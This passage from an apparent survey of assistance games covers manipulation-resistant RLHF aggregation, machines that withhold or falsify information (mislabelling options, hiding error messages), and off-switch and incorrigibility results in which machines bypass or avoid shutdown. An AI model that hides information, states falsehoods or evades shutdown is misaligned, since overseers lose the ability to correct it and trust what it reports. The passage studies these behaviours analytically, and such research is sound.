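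The conclusion depends on the type of encounter. In two of the paper's four types, always giving way remains the safest policy, because a quick decision about who goes first is safer than hesitation on both sides. The study also used simulated drivers who were assumed to care only about their own short-term payoff. It shows that a worst-case rule can backfire if people learn to rely on it, but not how many real drivers would do so.

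### Several users and one machine

Users who share a machine can have a reason to lie to it, even if it has no preferences of its own. Suppose three siblings have a joint investment account. Two want 10% in stocks and the third wants 70%. A machine that minimises their total squared loss chooses the average, 30%. If the third sibling claims to want 100%, the average rises to 40%, which is closer to what she wants. The other two then have a reason to claim 0%, and the account ends up at 33%. It would also end up at 33% if the third sibling really wanted 40%, because she would still claim 100%, so the machine learns almost nothing from what they say.

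Taking the *median* of the three requests removes the incentive to lie. With honest requests the median is 10%. The third sibling can't raise it by asking for more than 70%, and the other two already have what they want. The median rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can ever gain by lying. But the median doesn't depend on how far the third sibling's request is from the other two. In this example the total squared loss is 3,600, which is 50% more than the 2,400 from averaging honest requests.

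Protecting the worst-off sibling makes lying more rewarding. A machine that minimises the largest gap chooses 40%, halfway between 10% and 70%. If the third sibling claims 100%, the machine moves to 55%, which is further than she could move it under averaging. The worst case over types depends only on the designer's list of possible types when there is a single user, but with several users it depends on what they say, and whoever sounds worst off has the most influence.

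### Training a shared model on human feedback

The same problem arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People called labelers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers usually train one model on many people's labels.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labelers and two possible answers. Labeler 1 cares only about one feature, and labeler 2 only about another. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers are honest, the total value is 1 for A and ¾ for B, so the model gives A and labeler 1 gets ½. If labeler 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as labeler 2 likes it, their reports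 on that feature cancel out. Only the first feature then counts, so the model gives B, and labeler 1 gets ¾ while labeler 2 gets nothing.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the group's benefit by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including her, cares about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares ordinary pooling to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival ranked below it. Voters can hurt a strong rival by ranking it lower than they think it deserves. The paper's suggested defences include voting rules that are harder to manipulate, models that represent disagreement explicitly, and labels that record more than which answer is better.

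A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misstating her preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in some cases. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or choose between only two fixed options.

Their own method avoids this result by adding assumptions. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median separately for every feature, and allows for errors in the estimates by planning for the least favourable values. With d features, k labelers and n comparisons from each, the gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The shortfall from the best total is at most of the order of

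$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first term is the loss from using medians instead of averages, and it falls as the number of labelers grows. The second is the loss from estimation error, which rises with the number of labelers unless each provides more comparisons. If the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The factor k remains in this guarantee even if all the labelers want the same thing.

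Two of the assumptions are hard to meet. The model must be able to vary every feature independently, which is doubtful for features like length and detail. The median must also approach the average as the group grows. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but a group of a thousand families like the three siblings would still have a median of 10% and an average of 30%.

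### Random choice and majority votes

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify a simpler way to manipulate pooled labels. Suppose a labeler slightly prefers answer A and, like a Boltzmann-rational user, picks it 60% of the time. Training makes the model's choices match the pooled labels on average, so she can pull the model further towards A by picking A every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this setting more exaggeration always helps her.

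If every labeler already picks the answer she prefers, nobody can exaggerate further, and honest labeling becomes the best strategy. If each labeler also has the same weight on every question, the trained model has the same average effect as what economists call a *random dictatorship*, a machine that answers each question by choosing a labeler at random and doing what she would want.

A random dictatorship, which follows the answer of one randomly picked labeler, is strategyproof because a labeler's answer matters only if she is picked, and then answering truthfully serves her best. But it often chooses what the minority prefers. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and all of them care equally. Always choosing A is best. A random dictatorship chooses A only 80% of the time, so it achieves only 60% of the improvement that always choosing A would bring over tossing a coin.

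Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated this loss for four sets of real choices, compared with the model that would maximise everyone's total benefit:

| Decision | Benefit lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot response is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. These losses are far smaller than in the worst case, where a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose and the loss can be almost total. The researchers estimated preferences from people's choices, so the figures measure the loss from ensuring honesty, not how much lying that would prevent.

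A majority vote on each question is also strategyproof in this model. In the 80%/20% example it would lose nothing, because it would always choose A. It does badly when the minority has much more at stake, because a vote records only each person's side. Any rule that let people express how strongly they felt would have to give them a reason not to exaggerate.

### Charging for influence

Payments can give users a reason to report their preferences truthfully. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share one language model. Each group reports its size and its preferences, and the developer trains the model for the greatest total benefit, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They prove that without payments, a group can always gain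 by understating how much it values its least favourite answer, provided it values some answers more than others and gives every answer at least some value.

Their remedy charges each group for the harm its participation does to the others. Suppose the siblings with the joint account measure their losses in money. Without the third sibling, the other two would have 10% in stocks and lose nothing. With her, the account holds 30% in stocks and they lose 400 each, so she pays 800. Her own loss is 1,600, for a total of 2,400. If she claimed to want 100%, her own loss would fall to 900, but her payment would rise to 1,800, for a total of 2,700. She therefore does best by telling the truth, and the account holds the share of stocks that minimises the siblings' total loss.

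In principle, therefore, payments don't reduce accuracy. They do require money and computation, because to calculate each group's payment the developer must know what model it would have trained without that group, which means n extra training runs for n groups. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can reuse versions of the model saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the developer paying some of the groups.

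Experiments with the method used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Each group could exaggerate its size or its differences from the other group. Either lie produced a model that the group liked better, but its payment rose by more than the benefit, so honesty was best in every case tested. To save computation, the model was chosen from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report. If the developer's estimate of a group's preferences can be wrong by up to ε for any answer, the group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying about them.

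## Can a machine that shares the user's goals have reason to withhold information or to refuse correction?

A machine often knows things that the user doesn't, such as the state of the roads or the contents of a manual, and it controls much of what she sees. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a machine would ever leave her less informed than she could be, even if it shared her goals exactly. They find three situations in which it would, and several conditions under which it never needs to.

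In these games each player may see only part of the state of the world, which makes the games much harder to solve. One observation is *less informative* than another if someone could produce the first from the second, perhaps using random numbers, without knowing anything else about the world. A blurred photograph is less informative than a sharp one because anyone can blur the sharp one. A machine's action *interferes* with the user's observations if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given her a more informative observation. This definition excludes actions that hide something only as a side effect of useful work.

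Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the machine's strategy can allow for the interference. She will be less certain about the world, but her probabilities will still be correct on average. A user who doesn't know the strategy can't make that allowance, so the interference may bias her probabilities.

In the simplest cases, a machine that shares the user's goals does best by being open. Suppose it installs a program on a remote computer that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, because the average would be −0.5. If the machine turns on logging first, she sees any errors and runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. RLHF, by contrast, can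 reward a model for hiding error messages, because people then rate its work more highly.

Emmons and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to interfere with the user's observations if it knows nothing that she doesn't. She can remove or distort information in the full observation herself, and then act as she would have after the interference.

### Hiding what will not work

Now suppose the machine knows something the user doesn't. She asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics processors. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The machine knows which ones are compatible. It can't tell her, but it can remove versions from the list. She then installs one version from the list, which is worth 1 if it is compatible and 0 if it isn't.

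If four versions are available and only one is compatible, a user who sees the full list picks the right one a quarter of the time. If the machine removes the three incompatible versions, she always picks the right one, even if she doesn't know that the machine edited the list. In this game, every optimal pair of strategies involves interference.

The machine has no need to withhold information if it can send the user messages freely, since it could show her the full list and mark the compatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that unlimited communication from machine to user, with no penalty for sending messages, always removes this need. They still expect the incentive to withhold information to matter in practice, because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

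The example is consistent with the standard result in decision theory that extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, because she can always ignore it. If the user knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the short list that everything on it will work, which she couldn't infer from the full list. She also couldn't produce the short list from the full one without knowing which versions are compatible. The machine's strategy as a whole is therefore not interference, even though each removal is when judged as a single action.

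Emmons and colleagues prove a formal version of this. A machine's strategy *interferes* if, at some step, the machine could do something else that has the same effects on the world and gives the user more information, given that she knows the strategy. Every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of strategies for the user and the machine in which the machine's doesn't interfere. To prove this, they choose, from all the optimal strategies, one that leaves the user least uncertain about the state of the world. If a more informative strategy with the same effects existed, she could disregard the extra information and do just as well, so that strategy would also be optimal and they would have chosen it instead.

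This definition also covers omissions. For example, a machine that knows a door is locked interferes if it doesn't try the handle in front of the user, because trying it would show her that the door is locked and change nothing else.

The theorem extends the rule about single decision-makers to teams whose members act over time and affect what the others see. Earlier theorems about games with shared payoffs covered players who act once and simultaneously. The rule doesn't extend to rivals, who can all be worse off when everyone learns the same fact. The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal pair avoids interference, and that pair may require the user to behave as no real user would.

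### Drawing out a preference

Suppose the user has to choose one of two computers for a job. She has a strong preference between computers built for graphics processors and computers built for ordinary ones, and a weak preference between two makers of ordinary processors. The machine knows neither preference. Later it will choose a computer for her, and that choice is worth 10 if it fits her strong preference and 0 if it doesn't.

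Today both computers have ordinary processors, one from each maker. If the machine describes them correctly, she picks her favourite maker, which is worth 1. This reveals nothing about her strong preference, so the machine's later choice is a guess worth 5 on average, and the total is 6. If the machine instead labels one of the computers as a graphics computer, her choice reveals her strong preference. She then gets her favourite maker only half the time, but the later choice is always right, and the total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. (This assumes that all her possible preferences are equally likely.)

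An honest machine could also reach 10.5 if she used her choice as a code, choosing the first computer to signal that she prefers graphics processors and the second to signal that she doesn't. But she and the machine would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to give up her favourite maker to use it. If she picks what she likes best, the machine's best response is to mislabel the computers, which is interference even when the machine's strategy is judged as a whole.

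Communication in both directions removes this incentive too, because the machine can ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking becomes tiresome when the machine has many decisions to make. That is a weak defence of the trick in this example, where an honest question would bring the total to 11 minus the trouble of answering, so asking is better whenever that trouble is below 0.5. The calculation also leaves out what happens when she discovers that the labels were false and stops believing them. Of the three incentives, this one should probably worry designers most, because the machine states something false instead of withholding information.

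### Sparing an error-prone user

The remaining incentive arises even when neither player has any private information to convey. For example, a user must choose between two options, called flags, for a command she is about to run. One flag is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The machine can show her a short summary, which only identifies the better flag, or the full manual, which also shows how much better it is. With the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

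An ideal user would do equally well with either document. Suppose instead that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the better flag is worth v, she chooses it with probability $e^{v}/(e^{v}+1)$.

| What she reads | Mistakes if the better flag is worth 1 | Mistakes if it is worth 7 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 26.9% | 0.1% | 3.86 |
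| Short summary | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.93 |

With the manual, she knows when little is at stake and then chooses carelessly, while with the summary she is fairly careful every time. Mistakes bring her average below the maximum of 4 by 0.14 with the manual and by 0.07, roughly half as much, with the summary.

In this model, the least reliable users do worse with the summary than with the manual. At β = 0.1, the manual yields 2.60 and the summary 2.39, and the manual stays ahead until β reaches about 0.77. A very unreliable user needs to know when 7 is at stake, because that is when extra care is worth the most. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any single decision, additional information does no harm on average if β is low enough. If β is high enough, leaving information out helps, provided it concerns only how much better the best option is and never which option is best.

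They explain the example by saying that a manual is long and easy to misread. But the calculation doesn't use the manual's length, so a one-line manual would give the same result. That result depends on the Boltzmann assumption, and we can learn little from it about people who are confused by long documents.

The economics paper *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models an adviser who provides information to a decision-maker, who takes in as much of it as she finds worth the effort. An adviser whose only aim is to help her decide well may still withhold some information so that she concentrates on the issues that matter most.

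### Five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding something has a drawback. There are five products, each with one quality that only the user can see and another that only the machine may be able to see. Both qualities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product is worth their sum. The machine hides a fixed number of products, and the user then picks from the rest, usually favouring those that look best to her. The machine's best strategy is to hide the products that score lowest on the quality it sees, counting any score it doesn't know as 0.5. But this may hide the product that scores highest on the quality she sees.

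They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the machine knew two of the five scores and the user chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. When the user chose more reliably, it did better by hiding fewer. When the machine knew none of the scores, every additional hidden product lowered the payoff, which is consistent with the theorem about private information. The best number of products to hide increased with the number of scores the machine knew.

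The paper gives these results as graphs, but the averages for some extreme cases are easy to calculate:

| Products hidden | Machine knows all five scores, user picks at random | Machine knows all five, user picks the best she sees | Machine knows none, user picks the best she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
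| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If the machine could tell a reliable user its five scores, she would get about 1.48. Hiding two or three products achieves a little over half of the possible improvement on 1.33. So filtering is a fairly good substitute for telling her the scores, but a designer who can let the machine tell her should do that instead.

### Letting the user say no

A machine that shares the user's goals might also avoid her corrections. A machine with almost any goal has some reason not to let people switch it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that tries to serve the user, but is uncertain what she wants, would let her stop it.

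In their game, the machine is considering an action whose worth the user knows, while the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine can act at once, without giving her a chance to object. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, stress that the game describes any situation in which a machine could leave a decision to a person. Unlike in the case of the passenger's overrides at the fork, the machine decides whether the user gets to intervene.

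Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the machine acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and the user allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine should wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the user's decision is never worse than the alternatives if she always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. This is an example of the value of information, since the machine learns from her decision whether the action is good. A switch that turned the machine off at random would give it no such reason to wait.

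This theorem assumes that she knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when each side sees only part of the world, the machine may not defer to her, even if they share goals and she is perfectly rational. Giving her more information or letting the two communicate a little can make it defer less.

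### A user who makes mistakes

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e.$$

This falls to 2 at e = 0.4, and above that a risk-neutral machine does better by acting without asking. The threshold equals the machine's own error rate, since it would be wrong 40% of the time if it always acted. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the machine should defer exactly when the user is less likely than the machine to be wrong.

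The two kinds of mistake have different effects. Wängberg and colleagues derive a general formula for any belief and any pattern of errors. Let x be the probability that she stops a good action and y the probability that she allows a bad one. In the example, waiting is better than acting by

$$4\,(1-y) - 6x.$$

(The theorem's printed formula for the value of waiting has 1 − y where it should have y, but the proof is correct.) If x is zero, the value of waiting can't be negative, however many bad actions the user lets through. Waiting for a user who approves everything is no better or worse than acting without her. Only the risk that she will stop a good action gives the machine a reason to bypass her. *Human Control* (2023) lists assumptions under which a machine in an assistance game is sure to shut down when it should. One, similar to the condition above, is that the user never asks for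 an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the machine knows what she observes.

Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler barely understands what pressing a big red button would mean.

For adults, they assume Boltzmann-rational choices. If the machine's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

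$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ measures how quickly this probability rises as the action gets better. A *correction* is a decision that differs from the machine's own best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and her decisions depend closely on the action's worth. The second term is what the average loss would be if corrections happened at random.

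### A machine that plans for the worst

A machine that is averse to user risk chooses differently. In the running example, the action is good for one type of user and bad for the other. If the machine waits, the first type expects 10(1 − e) and the second expects −10e. The table shows how three machines would score their options, with higher scores being better.

| What the machine maximises | Act | Switch off | Wait | Choice |
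|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 2 | 0 | 6 − 10e | Waits if e is below 0.4, otherwise acts |
| Average over the worst-served half | −6 | 0 | 2 − 10e | Waits if e is below 0.2, otherwise switches off |
| Result for the worst-served type | −10 | 0 | −10e | Switches off if e is above 0 |

Neither of the cautious machines ever acts without permission. But the worst-case machine switches itself off if there is any chance that the user will approve something harmful, which makes it easy to control but useless. If she never errs, asking her and switching off both have a worst-case payoff of 0, so the machine asks only if it breaks ties by average payoff, as the coordinator did.

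The result changes if the machine measures each user's loss against the best outcome for her, as it also did for the taxi's default. Acting or switching off can then lose a user 10, while waiting loses either type 10e on average. That machine always asks unless she is always wrong. (If it could toss a coin between acting and switching off, neither type would lose more than 5 on average, and it would ask only if e were below one half.)

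### How uncertain should the machine be?

Uncertainty makes a machine defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making it as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

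Asking also takes up the user's time. If the time she spends replying is worth k to her, waiting for a reliable user yields 6 − k in the example, so waiting is worthwhile if k is below 4. If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.5. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, point out that if asking reduces the payoff at all, a machine that is certain of her preferences never asks, even if she is perfectly reliable. They count this as disabling the off switch. That seems too strong, because a machine can skip a question to save her time and still stop when she tells it to. The game uses the same action for skipping the question and for ignoring her instruction to stop, so it can't represent the difference.

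Benavoli and colleagues also tested machines that had to learn the user's preferences from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, the machine received 30 comparisons from a user who sometimes made mistakes, then decided whether to act, do nothing or ask. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Machines that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, with little difference between the three methods tested. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that provide no measure of uncertainty.

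The machine may be able to reduce its uncertainty without relying on the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game she is its only source of information. If the machine could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good and then decide, it would earn 6 however often she made mistakes. It would then have a reason to bypass any user who sometimes erred.

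One reply is that a machine with full and correct knowledge of what the user wants would do what she wants anyway, so she would lose nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a machine may still lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. The reply also assumes that what the machine has learned is correct.

### When the machine's model is wrong

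Suppose the user errs 5% of the time and the machine assigns a probability of 0.96 to the action being good. It calculates that acting yields 9.2 on average and waiting for her decision yields 9.1, so it acts. If 0.96 is correct, she gains 0.1 on average. But if the true probability is 0.6, acting yields 2 when waiting would have yielded 5.5, and she loses 3.5. Acting without asking her is worthwhile only if the machine assigns a probability of more than 97% to 0.96 being the right figure rather than 0.6. A machine that included this doubt in its probabilities would keep asking her, but one with a faulty model may leave it out.

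Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection using an example of a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely types the user is. One time in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The user then cannot stop the machine, because even if her orders change its belief about her type, it still believes that the risky action is better. The literal machine in the block-building task was just as hard to steer, although it had the correct payoffs.

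If the action is disastrous for the user 5% of the time, a faulty machine gives her an average payoff of at best 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so she would be better off without it. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores that too.

The designer can do better if she hard-wires the machine to obey a shutdown command. She orders the safe action, and if the machine starts on the risky one, she shuts it down. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can take a route where the command doesn't work, a faulty machine will take it. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly replaces what it expects to lose makes it indifferent, and then any small benefit from avoiding the button is enough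 to make it do so.

Another approach is to have the machine check its own model. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a user who gives a series of orders and sometimes errs. They prove that a machine that has a correct model and acts on the preferences it infers from all her orders does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and strictly better in the long run unless she never errs. Her mistakes partly cancel out over many orders, as the investor's did for the robo-adviser, but the machine has to disobey some of her orders to benefit from this.

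The machine's advantage over a blindly obedient one can vanish if its model of the user's preferences is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the machine judged actions by a list of features. If the list was missing features that mattered to her, the machine disobeyed too often, and she could be better off with blind obedience. If the list contained irrelevant features, the machine obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also found that a machine can be safer if it ignores its prior and uses the preferences that best fit her orders. Such a machine takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes for her, so a wrong estimate of that rate does no harm.

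They also propose a test in which the machine obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether its model of her preferences would have led it to obey each one anyway. If the model would have led it to obey nearly all of them, the machine starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped when features were missing from the model and did no harm when none were.

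Carey responds by describing an error that the test can't detect. Suppose the machine's software treats two different actions as the same one, and the machine performs the worse one whenever it tries to perform either. The user keeps ordering the better one. The machine predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but it keeps performing the worse action indefinitely, even if the better one is to shut down.

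The dispute is about what an off switch is for, not about the mathematics. The theorem about deferring to a reliable user holds if the machine's model includes the truth, and Carey's examples all break that condition. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when the designers have made an unforeseen mistake, so it shouldn't depend on their having got the prior, the reward function and the list of actions right. Carey would put the switch in a small separate module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The machine would also need to have no incentive to remove or avoid that module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

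## Can these games be solved, and do the resulting assistants help people?

The fork can be solved by hand because it has two types, two defaults and one decision. Larger games need an algorithm, and the obvious one soon becomes unusable as the games grow.

### The cost of an exact solution

The coordinator's POMDP grows quickly with the number of types. The taxi passenger had 216 possible prescriptions with three types, but would have 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, with ten, and the solver would have to consider all of them at every step.

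Malik and colleagues found that most of this work is unnecessary because the user knows the state of the world and her own type. Once the solver has fixed how the machine will respond to each of her actions, it can find the best action for each type separately. With ten types and six actions, that means checking 60 combinations of type and action instead of 60 million prescriptions. They proved that this shortcut finds an optimal pair of strategies.

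They tested it on a cooking task in which the user wants one of several recipes and each player can add one of two ingredients or wait. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved the task with six in 0.31 seconds.

Adding actions makes these games harder to solve than adding types does. A complete plan for the machine consists of an action now and a further plan for each action the user might take next. If both players have three actions, there are 3 plans for one step, 3 × 3³ = 81 for two steps and about 1.6 million for three. With four actions each, there are about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. Solvers discard inferior plans as they go, but in the cooking task a third ingredient still raised the new method's time to about five seconds, and the standard method did not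 finish within two hours. For larger versions, Malik and colleagues combined the shortcut with approximate solvers that sample possible futures.

The shortcut should also work for a machine that is averse to user risk, as long as its risk measure is monotone and each type can score her own costs by working backwards. Whatever plan the machine follows, each type's best response gives her the lowest possible score, and a machine with a monotone risk measure never prefers a higher one. But the solver would have to keep more plans in memory. A risk-neutral solver needs to keep only plans that are best for some belief, while a solver for the risk-averse machine could safely discard a plan only if another were at least as good for every type.

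### When both sides have private observations

The saving depends on the user knowing everything the machine knows. In the games that Emmons and colleagues study, the machine may know things the user doesn't, so each player has to plan for what the other may have seen.

A coordinator can still issue prescriptions, but they now have to cover every sequence of private observations. If a player makes one of two observations at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences after ten steps. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign one of two actions to each sequence, a number with 309 digits.

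Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the general problem of planning for two such teammates is NEXP-hard. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Assistance games with private observations on both sides include these team problems as a special case (when θ has only one possible value), so they are at least as hard. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-hard problem, so this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, as most hardness results in this field do. But it concerns the worst case, and many particular games are much easier. For example, the one-round method for building with blocks needs no long-range planning in games that meet its conditions.

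### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

In the work described so far, the solver knows the game in advance and plans for both players. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked what two separate players can achieve if they have to learn to work together. In their repeated game, the user's type can change arbitrarily between rounds, but the whole sequence of types is fixed before play starts.

They measure performance by *assistance regret*. Let σ<sup>U</sup> and σ<sup>M</sup> be strategies for the user and the machine, and let r<sub>t</sub> be the reward, between 0 and 1, that the players actually receive in round t. After T rounds, the regret is

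$$\alpha \max_{\sigma^U,\,\sigma^M} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\sigma^U, \sigma^M; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The first term is a share α of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. In a fixed pair, the user always takes the same action when she has the same type, and the machine always gives the same response to the same action. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

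With ten types, six user actions and four roads, there are 6¹⁰ × 4⁶ pairs of strategies, or about 250 billion, which is too many to try. But a machine strategy can be thought of as a menu that lists the machine's response to each user action. Given a menu, each type picks the item that is best for her, so the search only has to cover menus.

Adding options to a menu has diminishing returns, which makes the search easier. Suppose a taxi has two buttons and three roads, and its passengers belong to six equally common types. Road A suits types 1, 2, 4 and 5, road B suits types 1, 2 and 3, and road C suits types 4, 5 and 6. Adding road B to an empty menu helps three types. Adding it to a menu that already has road A helps only type 3, because A already suits types 1 and 2. A function is called *submodular* if adding an item to a collection never increases the function's value by more than adding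 the same item to a smaller collection contained in it.

Fast methods can approximately maximise submodular functions. The simplest is to keep adding whichever item helps most. Here it starts with A, which serves four types, and then adds B or C, either of which serves one more. The best menu, B and C, serves all six, so the simple method achieves five-sixths of the maximum.

The method can do worse than the best menu, but it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best menu's value. Suppose the best menu has k buttons. Because of diminishing returns, adding at least one of them would close 1/k or more of the remaining gap between the current menu and the best one. After k additions, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the best menu's value. This limit is 25% for two buttons and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows.

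That argument works if the buttons only convey information. When the user's action also earns reward, it matters which action each response is attached to, and the simple method guarantees only half. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recover the 63% guarantee by solving an easier problem in which a menu can contain fractions of items, such as 60% of road B and 40% of road C for the same button. They then randomly convert the fractions into a real menu, losing at most 37% of the value on average.

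### Why the user should rarely change her strategy

This gives an algorithm for a planner who controls both players, but the user and the machine have to act separately, so the user leads and the machine follows. The user runs the planner's algorithm on all her past types and plays her half of the pair it recommends. The machine has no access to this calculation. For each action she might take, it keeps a separate record of how well its responses have worked.

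When she changes her strategy, some of the machine's records become misleading. Pressing the left button may have meant "road B" last week and mean "road C" now. To adapt quickly, the machine needs a learning method that never rules out any response completely. Even so, they lose more reward the more often she switches. If she switches p times in T rounds, the machine's loss from having to adapt to her is roughly proportional to √(Tp).

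Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design a planner that switches only about √T times, partly by reusing the same random numbers in every round when it converts fractions into a menu. Fresh numbers could change the menu even when the fractions stayed the same. With p = √T, the machine's loss is about √(T × √T) = T<sup>3/4</sup>, and the loss for the whole system grows at the same rate. In the earlier example of the unlabelled button, neither player gained by abandoning a bad convention alone. This arrangement deals with that problem by having the user change first and accept some bad rounds until the machine follows.

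The players can speed this up by agreeing beforehand on a code that gives certain sequences of actions a meaning. The user can then spell out the machine's new strategy instead of waiting for it to learn by trial and error. In the example with six actions and four roads, the machine has 4⁶ = 4,096 strategies, so the user can specify any of them with a sequence of five actions. With such a code, regret grows at about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

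These rates are a poor guide to how soon a real pair would do well. With the unstated constants set to 1, the T<sup>3/4</sup> bound for this example exceeds the number of rounds until about round 300 billion. With the shared code, that point comes at about round 120 million. The guarantee for the robo-adviser was similarly pessimistic. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say their bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions, and real performance could be much better.

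The theorem's division of labour is also awkward for a human user, and suits two programs better than a passenger and a taxi. The machine's part is simple, since any learning method that tracks changes well enough will do, but the user has to remember every type she has had and solve an optimisation problem in each round.

### Why nobody can guarantee more than 63%

The buttons-and-roads problem is a version of *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Each road is the set of types it suits. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover all the elements from cases where no k sets cover noticeably more than 63% of them.

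Suppose a fast learning algorithm had low regret with α above 1 − 1/e. One could turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, let the algorithm play it, and look at the average reward. The reward would eventually rise above 63% if and only if k sets covered everything. This would give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which is possible only if RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it may miss some "yes" answers but never gives a false one. Complexity theorists generally expect RP and NP to differ.

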